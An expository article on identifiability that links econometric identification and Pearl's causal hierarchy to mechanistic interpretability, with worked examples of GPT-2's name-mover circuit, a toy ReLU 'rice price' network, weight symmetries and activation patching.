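# Identifiability in mechanistic interpretability: what interventions on a neural network can and cannot establish

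## What does it mean for a claim to be identified?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out which parts of the network produce it and what procedure those parts carry out. Researchers work mostly by experiment. They run a network on chosen inputs, record the intermediate values it computes, overwrite some of them, and see how the output changes. From the results, they argue that a particular small set of components does a particular job.

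Economists worked out the idea of identifiability in the 1940s. A claim is identified if enough evidence of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, would settle it. If two incompatible claims fit all the evidence of that kind that could ever be collected, neither is identified. Explanations of neural networks can have this problem, since quite different accounts of a network's insides may agree with every experiment anyone has run on it. Researchers in econometrics and causal inference have defined identifiability exactly, but they did so while working on problems much simpler than a neural network.

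### Supply and demand

The textbook identification problem is to estimate how strongly demand for a good responds to its price from a record of the price and quantity sold on many days. Each day's price and quantity mark where that day's demand and supply curves crossed, so the record gives only one point on each curve. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many meanings of identification, traces the problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve revealed by shifts in demand.

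The economist Tjalling Koopmans later showed exactly what goes wrong, and the argument of Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, is easy to follow with some invented numbers. Let p be the price and q the quantity, and suppose that the true curves are

demand: q = 100 − 2p + u

supply: q = 10 + p + v

Here u and v stand for everything else that affects buyers and sellers from day to day. Nobody observes them, and each averages zero. When both are zero, the curves cross at a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. On a day with u = 6 and v = 0, they cross at 32 and 42. The recorded data are points like these, scattered around (30, 40).

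Koopmans imagined someone who knows the true equations and, "taking delight in fraud", mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives q = 70 − p + u′, where u′ is (2u + v)/3. One sixth of demand plus five sixths of supply gives q = 25 + p/2 + v′, where v′ is (u + 5v)/6. This person presents the first mixture as the demand curve and the second as the supply curve. Both are plausible, since one slopes down, the other slopes up, and the new disturbances average zero like the old ones. Every day in the record also satisfies both, because numbers that satisfy two equations satisfy any mixture of them. On the day with price 32 and quantity 42, for instance, u′ is 4, and 70 − 32 + 4 is 42. No analysis of the daily prices and quantities can therefore expose the fraud, however many days are recorded.

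The choice between the curves matters when somebody acts on it. If a government fixes the price at 40, buyers will want 20 units on an average day, but the false demand curve gives 30.

The economist can distinguish the true demand curve from the false one by using something that shifts supply but not demand. Koopmans used rainfall, which changes the harvest of a crop but, by assumption, not people's demand for it. Let supply become q = 10 + p + 3r + v, where r is the amount by which rainfall exceeds its usual level. When r = 0, the average price and quantity are still 30 and 40. When r = 5, they are 25 and 50. Both points lie on the true demand curve, and quantity rises by ten when price falls by five, so the slope is −2. The false demand curve gives a quantity of 45 at a price of 25, instead of the observed 50. It could fit both points only if rainfall entered the demand equation, which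 the assumptions rule out.

The supply curve is still not identified. The false supply equation q = 25 + p/2 + 2.5r + v′ fits both wet and ordinary seasons, because rain shifts supply along the demand curve and we don't yet have a variable that shifts demand along the supply curve. Consumers' income could be that variable if it affected only demand.

Identifying demand this way requires that rainfall be absent from the demand equation, be statistically independent of u and v, and affect supply. We can use the records to test the last condition. In this model the records can't be used to test the other two, so we have to justify them from knowledge of farming and of buyers.

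### The formal definition

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, turned the example into a general theory. A *structure*, in their vocabulary, is one complete account of how the data arise: particular equations with every number filled in, and a particular probability distribution for the variables that nobody observes. A *model* is a set of structures, namely those that the investigator is prepared to consider. Each structure S generates exactly one probability distribution of the observed variables, written H(y | S). Two structures S and S* are *observationally equivalent* if

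H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y.

A quantity θ that a structure determines, such as the slope of demand, is identified in a structure S₀ if it has the same value in every structure in the model that is observationally equivalent to S₀. Causality researchers call the exact quantity that a study is meant to determine its *estimand*, and they call a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish an *equivalence class*. In the market without rainfall, the true pair of curves and the prankster's pair belong to one equivalence class. The estimand is the demand slope, which is −2 in one pair and −1 in the other, so it is not identified.

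The definition applies to one quantity at a time, so some quantities can be identified even when the rest of the structure is not. Koopmans gave a case in which demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. Combining the demand equation with some of the supply equation then changes the price slope but scales both income effects by the same factor, so their ratio is the same in every equivalent structure. Sales records could be enough to determine how much last year's income matters relative to this year's, but not how demand responds to price.

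Identification also depends on the model. Extra assumptions rule out some structures, and a quantity may become identified when fewer remain. Koopmans noted that in the rainfall market, assuming that u and v are independent would identify the supply curve as well. Koopmans and Reiersol thought scientific honesty required that assumptions rest on prior knowledge, and perhaps on simplicity, but not on the wish to identify a particular quantity. Experiments also require assumptions. Lewbel points out that even a randomized trial assumes that subjects do not drop out selectively or influence one another.

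Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, studied the common case in which the candidate structures differ only in a finite list of numbers, the parameters. A parameter value is globally identified if no other value is equivalent to it, and locally identified if no nearby value is. If the distribution of the data depends on θ only through θ², then 3 and −3 are equivalent, so each is locally but not globally identified. Rothenberg proved that, under weak regularity conditions, a value is locally identified if and only if the information matrix is nonsingular there. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Roughly, if it is singular, the parameters can shift together in some direction without changing the distribution of the data.

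When a quantity is not identified, the evidence may still narrow down its possible values. The *identified set* holds all the values of an estimand that fit both the evidence and the assumptions. If it holds a single value, the estimand is *point identified*, which is what people usually mean by "identified". *Partial identification* is the study of cases where the set holds more than one value but not every value. In the market without rain, any downward slope fits the record, so the evidence doesn't restrict the slope any further on its own. It does restrict the slope and intercept together, because every admissible demand curve has to pass through the average point, a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. That excludes q = 90 − p, for example, but leaves infinitely many other lines. Econometricians have methods for deriving such sets in harder cases.

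All these definitions assume that the investigator knows the distribution of the observed variables perfectly, as if the data were unlimited. Koopmans made this assumption, which he called unrealistic, to separate *estimation*, which infers the distribution from a limited sample, from identification, which infers the structure from that distribution. In the rainfall market, a hundred seasons of data give the demand slope with some error, and ten thousand seasons typically cut that error to a tenth. In the market without rain, the economist can describe the cloud much more precisely with ten thousand days of data than with a hundred, but learns no more about the slope.

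Worse, a regression may give a precise number that looks like an answer. If u and v are independent and equally variable, the slope from an ordinary regression of quantity on price converges to −0.5 as more days are observed, and its margin of error shrinks towards zero, even though neither curve has that slope.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A day on which the price happens to be 40 differs from a day on which the government has fixed it at 40. The first tells an observer something about u and v, which must have pushed the price up. The second does not. Causal inference builds this distinction into its notation, and the basic object is the *structural causal model*, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define by four ingredients: background variables that come from outside; the variables of interest; for each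 of these a function that computes it from its direct causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution for the background variables. (Such a model is fully specified, so in the older vocabulary it is a structure.)

The *do-operator* represents setting a variable from outside the model. To compute the effect of do(X = x), we replace the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leave the other functions unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in this altered model, whereas P(Y | X = x) is its distribution among the cases where X took the value x without intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an observer who learns only the sum X and the difference Y of two dice. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is certain to be 0. Setting the reported sum to 2, whatever the dice show,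 doesn't change the dice, so the probability of a zero difference remains one in six.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. *Intervention* concerns what would happen if someone acted. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of doubling a price. A *counterfactual* question concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels.

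A small example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows why. X is 1 if a patient receives a treatment, Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and the background variables are two fair coins, each landing 0 or 1. In model A, the first coin decides the treatment and the second decides recovery. In model B, patients receive the treatment when their two coins match, and they recover when the first coin lands 1, except that a patient whose first coin lands 0 and second lands 1 would also recover if treated.

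| Coins | A: X, Y observed | A: Y under do(X = 1) | B: X, Y observed | B: Y under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both models produce each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery a quarter of the time, so they are observationally equivalent. But if everybody is treated, half the patients recover in A and three quarters in B. Records of ordinary cases cannot reveal the treatment's effect in B, because the patients it would help never ordinarily receive it.

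An experiment would distinguish A from B, but not from a third model, C. In C, the first coin again decides the treatment, treated patients recover if the second coin lands 1, and untreated patients recover if it lands 0. As in A, half the patients recover whether everyone is treated or no one is. A and C are *interventionally equivalent*, meaning that they agree on the result of every intervention in a stated set, here all those that fix X or Y. But they disagree about what would have happened to a patient who took the treatment and died. Without the treatment, this patient would still have died in A but would have lived in C. The treatment makes no difference to anyone in A, while in C it determines whether each patient recovers, and it helps as many as it harms. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, make the general point in terms of distributions.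 A randomised trial identifies the distribution of outcomes with the treatment and the distribution without it, but not how the two outcomes pair up within the same person.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the gap between levels in these models is typical. If we draw a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that facts at a lower level will determine all the facts at a higher one. Causal inference is still possible, but evidence from a lower level must be combined with assumptions to support conclusions about a higher one, as the price records had to be combined with an assumption about rain.

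### The parts of a language model

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can show how these ideas apply to neural networks. It is tiny by present standards, but interpretability researchers still use it as a test subject. A language model receives text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a *logit* for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

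The computation runs through a stack of *layers*, twelve in GPT-2 small. Any number or vector of numbers that the network computes is an *activation*. At each token's position, the network keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result, so if the stream holds x and a layer's attention output is y, the stream then holds x + y. The attention output is a sum over *attention heads*, of which GPT-2 small has twelve per layer and 144 in all. A head moves information from one position to another. It assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (researchers say that it "attends" to those with large weights) and adds a transformed mixture of the information at those positions to the stream. Other blocks, called MLPs, process each position separately.

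A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. *Feature* has no settled meaning. Many researchers use it for a direction in activation space that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a sentiment. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, calls any subspace of a representation a feature and treats the subspace's meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

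The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task called *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words could follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same network on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two accuracy figures need not conflict, because the lower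 one probably reflects a stricter test in which the right name has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. "How well does GPT-2 small do this task?" could therefore refer to several estimands, and a study has to specify which one it means.

The explanation that Wang and colleagues proposed consists of a procedure and a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries it out. The procedure is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the circuit, duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) pass this information to the final position and steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

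Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the network. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero, but that value is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual size of the output. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used average outputs instead, taken over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. An average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every one of those sentences repeats a name. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from a run on a different input. Wang and colleagues also used path patching, a more selective version that makes the replacement only along chosen routes through the network. When they patched in outputs from sentences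 with unrelated names, they found that a few late heads strongly affected the gap between "Mary" and "John". Three of them had been widening the gap in favor of the right answer, and two had been narrowing it.

In causal terms, the network is a structural causal model whose functions are all known. Ablation and patching are do-operations that set the same variable to different values, so Pearl's levels apply directly. A name mover head's attention to a name correlates with how much it raises that name's score, at above 0.81 across 500 examples, which is an association. The change in the gap after patching is the effect of an intervention. Whether the network would have scored "John" higher on one particular sentence, had one head's output been different, is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often report evidence from one level in language that belongs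 to a higher one. In their example, if editing an activation changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, that establishes an effect under the conditions tested. It does not establish that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, because other candidates may pass the same test.

That last worry is about identification, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) defined in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by borrowing from Rothenberg. For a given behaviour and a given set of standards, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the standards. Two candidates are different if they describe different procedures, or the same procedure in different parts of the network. In networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidates, they usually found several that met the standards.

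## What can stay unidentified when every weight can be read and changed?

The economist in the rainfall market never saw the disturbances u and v, and no doctor can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who took it and died. Researchers who study a neural network seem to have neither problem. If they have its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they can record every activation, overwrite any of them and repeat a run as often as they like.

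Interpretability researchers who can read and change every weight can determine what a network would do on a given input if a named activation took a different value. But they usually want to know more than that.

### Running the counterfactual

The causal hierarchy theorem from the previous section explains why counterfactuals are so hard to establish elsewhere in science. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one in a model M if every structural causal model over the same variables that agrees with M on everything at the lower level also agrees with it on everything at the higher level. According to the theorem, the models in which this happens form a set of measure zero.

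A set of measure zero can still contain models, and Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which X copies a coin flip and Y copies X. Setting X to 1 always makes Y equal 1, and setting X to 0 always makes Y equal 0, so the two outcomes can pair up in only one way. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends the argument to any fully deterministic model with finitely many variables. Each experiment on such a model has one possible outcome, so the only joint distribution that fits the results gives probability one to the full list of outcomes.

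A neural network meets this condition once its input is fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a structural causal model whose only background variable is the input. Given the input and the intervention, every activation and the output follow, with nothing random in between. (If a language model picks its next token at random, the random numbers are background variables too, and the experimenter has to save and reuse them.)

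A network with one input and two hidden units, or neurons, is enough to show how this works. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 2)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

We can think of y as the price of x kilograms of rice, where the first two kilograms cost three coins each and any rice beyond that costs one coin a kilogram. When x is 4, h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2 and the price is 8 coins.

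We can compute what the price would have been on this input if h₂ had been 0. The standard method has three steps: work out the background conditions from what happened, replace the function that sets the altered variable, and recompute everything that depends on it. With a patient, the first step usually fails because nobody observes all the background conditions. Here the only background condition is x = 4, which is on record. Replacing the function for h₂ with the constant 0 and recomputing gives a price of 12. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about sciences that have worked out the underlying mechanisms, where researchers can simulate those mechanisms to answer any causal question.

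The previous section's models A and C agreed on the average result of every experiment but disagreed about a treated patient who died. If an experimenter could copy that patient, including the coins, and leave the copy untreated, one trial would settle the disagreement. Researchers can do this with a network by rerunning prompts with and without an intervention, as long as they compare the runs prompt by prompt. Suppose a network answers 80% of questions correctly both before and after an ablation. The ablation may have changed no answers, or it may have made a fifth of all the answers wrong and corrected another fifth. Comparing the two runs on each question distinguishes these cases, even though their averages are the same.

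Ibeling and Icard also proved that no amount of experimental data can statistically verify an assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals in general. Interpretability researchers don't have to verify their assumption statistically, because they know from the program that runs the network that it has no hidden causes.

### What the runs leave open

We can work out the result of any experiment on the rice network with pencil and paper, but there is still more than one account of how it computes the price.

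On the *refund account*, the network computes the price as three coins for every kilogram minus two for each kilogram above the second. The variables are the total, h₁, and the excess, h₂. On the *split account*, the network divides the purchase into a basic part of up to two kilograms and an excess, then adds three coins per kilogram of the basic part to one per kilogram of the excess. The variables are the basic part, h₁ − h₂, and the excess, h₂.

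Both accounts give the right price for every purchase and predict the results of interventions. For example, if we reduce the basic part of input 4 from 2 to 1 and leave the excess at 2, the split account predicts a price of 3 + 2 = 5. To make this change in the network, we set h₁ to 3 and leave h₂ at 2, which gives 9 − 4 = 5.

Each variable in the refund account is a single hidden unit, which is a reasonable ground for preferring that account. But the preference rests on an assumption about which groupings of activations count as variables, and researchers who look for features in directions that combine many units have already dropped that assumption. Each account has its own *alignment map*, the function that specifies which network states stand for which values of an algorithm's variables, and we can't determine which map to use by running the network.

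Even with a fixed map, agreement on behaviour is weak evidence for an algorithm. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the hierarchy theorem in which agreement between a detailed model and a simplified one at one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never guarantees agreement at a higher level. Deterministic networks may be exceptions here too, but a researcher can rely on that only after checking the interventions.

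Even with full access to the weights, a particular set of interventions may fail to distinguish between some candidate circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between candidate circuits in a toy network, describes transplanting activations between runs on a clean and a corrupted input. The tests picked out one set of units as the best circuit, but all versions of that circuit with the same units and different connections between them scored the same.

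Untested inputs are another source of uncertainty. Suppose we test the rice network only on purchases of up to two kilograms. Then h₂ is always zero, and the claim that the price is 3h₁ passes every test. But on input 4, 3h₁ is 12 and the network outputs 8. No number of tests on small purchases would expose the mistake. If a claim is about the average over a stated population of inputs, a large enough random sample from that population will settle it. Testing alone cannot establish a claim about all possible text, because there are too many inputs to try. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

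Finally, a researcher may know several effects exactly but have no way to tell which one a word like "responsible" refers to. On input 4, setting h₂ to zero raises the price by 4, while setting it to 1, its value on input 3, raises the price by 2. Either number could be the extent to which h₂ is responsible for the price on input 4.

### Why recorded activations do not reveal the wiring

Determinism makes counterfactuals easy to compute, but it also defeats a common method of learning causal structure from data. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Statisticians often try to infer such a graph from data by ruling out an arrow between two variables if they are independent once the values of certain others are known. This inference assumes *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph.

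In the rice network, h₁ and y are both constants once x is known. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so h₁ and y are independent given x, and the rule would delete the arrow between them even though y depends on h₁. The opposite inference remains sound, since variables that the graph separates are independent. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* concludes that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations, and suggests *factored space models*, which define independence differently, as a possible remedy.

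The problem extends beyond one statistical rule. A second network could be the same as the first except that h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 2), so that the hidden units form a chain instead of working in parallel. For every x, the two networks have the same h₁, h₂ and price. We therefore couldn't tell which network produced a complete record of every activation on every input, but we can distinguish them by intervening. If we set h₁ to 0 on input 4, h₂ stays at 2 in the parallel network and the price becomes −4. In the chain, h₂ and the price both become 0.

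### Different weights, same function

Many AI companies let customers query a model but not inspect it. How much could a customer with unlimited queries learn about the weights?

Networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. If we swap the two hidden units of the rice network, along with their weights, only the labels change. We can also rescale a unit by multiplying its incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, which gives h₂ = ReLU(10x − 20) and y = 3h₁ − 0.2h₂. On input 4, h₂ is now 20 instead of 2, but the price is still 12 − 4 = 8. This works for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that swapping units preserves the outputs whatever function the units apply, but rescaling them requires this property of ReLU and fails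 for other common choices, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) uses the term "observationally equivalent", as econometricians do, for two settings of the weights that give the same output for every input. Outputs can identify at most an equivalence class of weights, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) aims to identify that class.

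These symmetries are harmless for most purposes in interpretability. Setting h₂ to zero, or to its value on another input, has the same effect on the price in both versions. But adding 1 to h₂ lowers the price by 2 in the original network and by 0.2 in the rescaled one. A claim about the effect of an intervention of a given size therefore depends on a scale that the network's behaviour doesn't determine.

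The weights of an attention head can vary in more ways without changing what the network computes. A head computes a *query* vector at one position and *key* vectors at others, and their dot products determine where it attends. If we transform all the queries by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys, every dot product stays the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this symmetry and a similar one in the weights that carry information from the attended positions to the output. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that, outside a negligible set of weights, two settings of a multi-head attention layer compute the same function only if these transformations and a reordering of the heads can turn one into the other.

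In GPT-2 small, where queries and keys have 64 entries, this gives each head 2 × 64² = 8,192 directions in which its weights can move without affecting behaviour. The 144 heads together have about 1.2 million such directions, in a network of 124 million weights. Some of the equivalent settings are arbitrarily close to the actual one, so behaviour doesn't identify the weights even locally, in Rothenberg's sense. Behaviour therefore can't fix the meaning of, say, the third entry of a query vector. The head attends to the same tokens in all these versions. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), it was still an open problem in January 2026 whether further symmetries appear when many attention layers are stacked.

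### Recovering weights from outputs

Apart from such symmetries, outputs can reveal a lot about a network's weights. If we plot the price against x in the rice network, the line is flat up to 0, has a slope of 3 between 0 and 2, and a slope of 1 after that. Each kink shows where a unit switches on. The slope changes by +3 at the first kink and by −2 at the second, and each change equals the unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. We can't separate the two factors, because rescaling changes them without changing their product.

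Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. When a network has many inputs, the kinks become surfaces in input space. A first-layer unit's surface is flat, but a later unit's surface bends where it crosses an earlier unit's, and the amount of bending reveals the weight between them. They proved that the surfaces determine the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights, up to swapping and rescaling, for almost every fully connected ReLU network that meets two conditions. The surfaces of any two connected units must cross, and the network must not compute the same linear function on both sides of a surface. They used queries alone to reconstruct the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

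In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe two ways the conditions can fail. Some units are never active on any input, and some pairs of connected units are never active together. In the second case, the weight between the two units can usually change slightly without affecting any output. They proved that when no layer is narrower than the input, a non-negligible share of possible weight settings has no such hidden symmetries. Their experiments with randomly initialised networks suggest that the chance that a network has none rises as the layers and the input get wider together, but falls towards zero as it gets deeper.

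Algorithms for learning a network from queries have also improved. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, gave efficient methods for learning networks with one hidden layer, and many with two, provided that the weights avoid certain special arrangements. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, removed that condition for networks with one hidden layer, even those with more units than they need. Their algorithm is guaranteed to produce a network whose outputs are close to the original's on average for normally distributed inputs, but that network need not have the same hidden units.

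A network's behaviour can also determine some properties of its activations without determining the activations themselves. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard technical conditions, if two models behave identically, an invertible affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. So if a linear classifier can read a concept from one model's final layer, some linear classifier can read it from the other's. But the map can change angles, so behaviour doesn't determine whether two concepts lie along perpendicular directions.

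The rice network shows what each further kind of access adds, assuming unlimited use of it.

| Access | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and see outputs | The price of any purchase | The scale and order of the units; whether they work in parallel or in a chain |
| Also record activations | The scale and order: h₂ is 2 on input 4, not 20 | Parallel or chain |
| Also set activations | Parallel: setting h₁ to 0 on input 4 gives −4, not 0 | The refund account or the split account |
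| Also read the weights | Facts about infinitely many inputs at once, such as that h₂ is zero whenever x is at most 2 | The refund account or the split account |

More access doesn't help with the last question, because both accounts are already correct about everything the network does.

### What a claim needs to specify

Joshi and colleagues propose that interpretability researchers state three things about every claim: the estimand; the *intervention class*, meaning the manipulations the claim covers; and the equivalence class of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. In their definition, evidence identifies an estimand up to an equivalence class if the estimand is the same for every hypothesis within a class and differs between classes. They compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to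 a magnet.

For example, the claim might be that a name mover head in GPT-2 small helps to produce the right name. The estimand could be the average change in the gap between the two names' logits caused by replacing the head's output with an average output. The intervention class is then that replacement, applied to sentences from the 15 templates. The equivalence class contains every account of the head that predicts the same changes. It may include both the hypothesis that the head copies names in any text and the hypothesis that it does so only in sentences like these.

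Joshi and colleagues add that the acceptable equivalence class can depend on the use. Classifying inputs with a linear probe requires knowing the activations only up to an affine map. Steering a model may require identifying a concept's subspace, and editing a piece of knowledge may require identifying individual coordinates.

This framework is useful, but they go too far in writing that counterfactual claims about a model's output remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. For a named activation and a given prompt, one can carry out the intervention and observe the output. Their formal definition asks for the output under the intervention while "holding all other external factors fixed", and in a network those factors are the prompt and any saved random numbers, which can be reused. In their refusal example, they accept that if changing an activation makes the model refuse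 a prompt that had previously got past its safeguards, the change would have caused refusal on that run.

Wu and Wang place counterfactuals about individuals at the top of the hierarchy because they require stronger assumptions than any other causal quantity. The order of difficulty is reversed in a neural network, where researchers can compute the counterfactual for a single prompt with one extra run but have to estimate the average over all prompts from a sample.

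Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test this, we have to decide which activations would have been different, what values they would have had, and which others would have stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactuals require a choice of what to hold fixed. We have to make this choice even for the rice network, for example when we ask what four kilograms would have cost if the basic part had been 1 instead of 2. If the excess stays at 2, the price is 5, but if the total stays at 4, the excess becomes 3 and the price is 6.

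## What effect does activation patching measure?

Activation patching also requires a choice of what to hold fixed. When researchers replace an attention head's output with its value from another prompt, the rest of the network still runs on some prompt, and the head's measured effect can depend on which prompt they choose.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem in *causal mediation analysis*, which divides a treatment's effect among the routes by which it works. A variable on one of these routes is called a *mediator*. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and recovers only with both. If we give the drug but withhold the aspirin, the patient stays ill, which suggests that the whole recovery came through the aspirin. But the patient also stays ill if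 we give the aspirin without the drug, which suggests that none of it did.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the two usual directions of patching correspond to these two experiments, and that they can rank the same components very differently in language models.

### Noising and denoising

A patching study compares a *clean* prompt x, on which the network shows the behaviour being studied, with a *corrupted* prompt x′, which lacks what triggers that behaviour. Let M be the component under study, M(x) its output on x, and Y a score such as the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Y(x) is the score of an ordinary run on x. Y(x, M(x′)) is the score when the network runs on x but M's output is replaced by its output on x′.

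Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it *noising* to put a corrupted value into a clean run, and *denoising* to put a clean value into a corrupted run. Mediation analysis supplies names for what these experiments measure:

total effect: TE = Y(x) − Y(x′)

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

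pure direct effect: PDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, which is how much the score falls when we corrupt only M. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, which is how much the score rises when we restore only M. Subtracting one from the other gives the *interaction*:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′)

So noising measures PIE + INT, and denoising measures PIE alone. The interaction is positive if M matters more when the rest of the network is running on the clean prompt, and negative if it matters less. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT. Noising counts the interaction as part of the component's effect, while denoising counts it as part of the effect of the rest of the network.

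(Authors use these names inconsistently. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the pure direct effect in 1992, and Pearl later renamed it "natural". Pearl's natural indirect effect is the *pure* indirect effect in the list above, which follows Vaidyanathan and colleagues.)

In the simplest examples, the output depends only on M and a bypass B, which stands for every route from the prompt to the output that avoids M. M and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

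| | M AND B | M OR B | M + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(x) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted run, Y(x′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only M corrupted, Y(x, M(x′)) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only M restored, Y(x′, M(x)) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising effect, NIE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect, PIE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction, INT | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND network, corrupting M destroys the output, but restoring M alone doesn't bring it back. In the OR network, corrupting M doesn't change the output because B can produce it alone, but restoring M is enough to bring the output back when both are corrupted. A researcher who used only noising would therefore conclude that M is essential in the AND network and irrelevant in the OR network, and one who used only denoising would conclude the reverse. Noising and denoising agree when the components' contributions are additive.

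Heimersheim and Nanda had already used AND and OR gates to warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. In their terms, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. But *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which patches in both directions, cautions that restoring the behaviour does not prove that the patched heads form a sufficient subnetwork, because the rest of the model is still running.

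### The recanting witness

In medicine, indirect effects are hard to measure even with experiments. Pearl, citing Robins and Greenland, noted that we would have to test the same patients twice, since we can't tell how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if given the drug being tested. Researchers usually rely on assumptions instead. Jiang, Hughes and Hejazi (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Indirect Effects When Mediators Are Left-Censored*, estimated how much of an antibody treatment's protection against severe COVID-19 comes from clearing viral RNA. They point out that the standard analysis assumes independence between what would happen under two incompatible treatments, which even a randomised trial can't guarantee.

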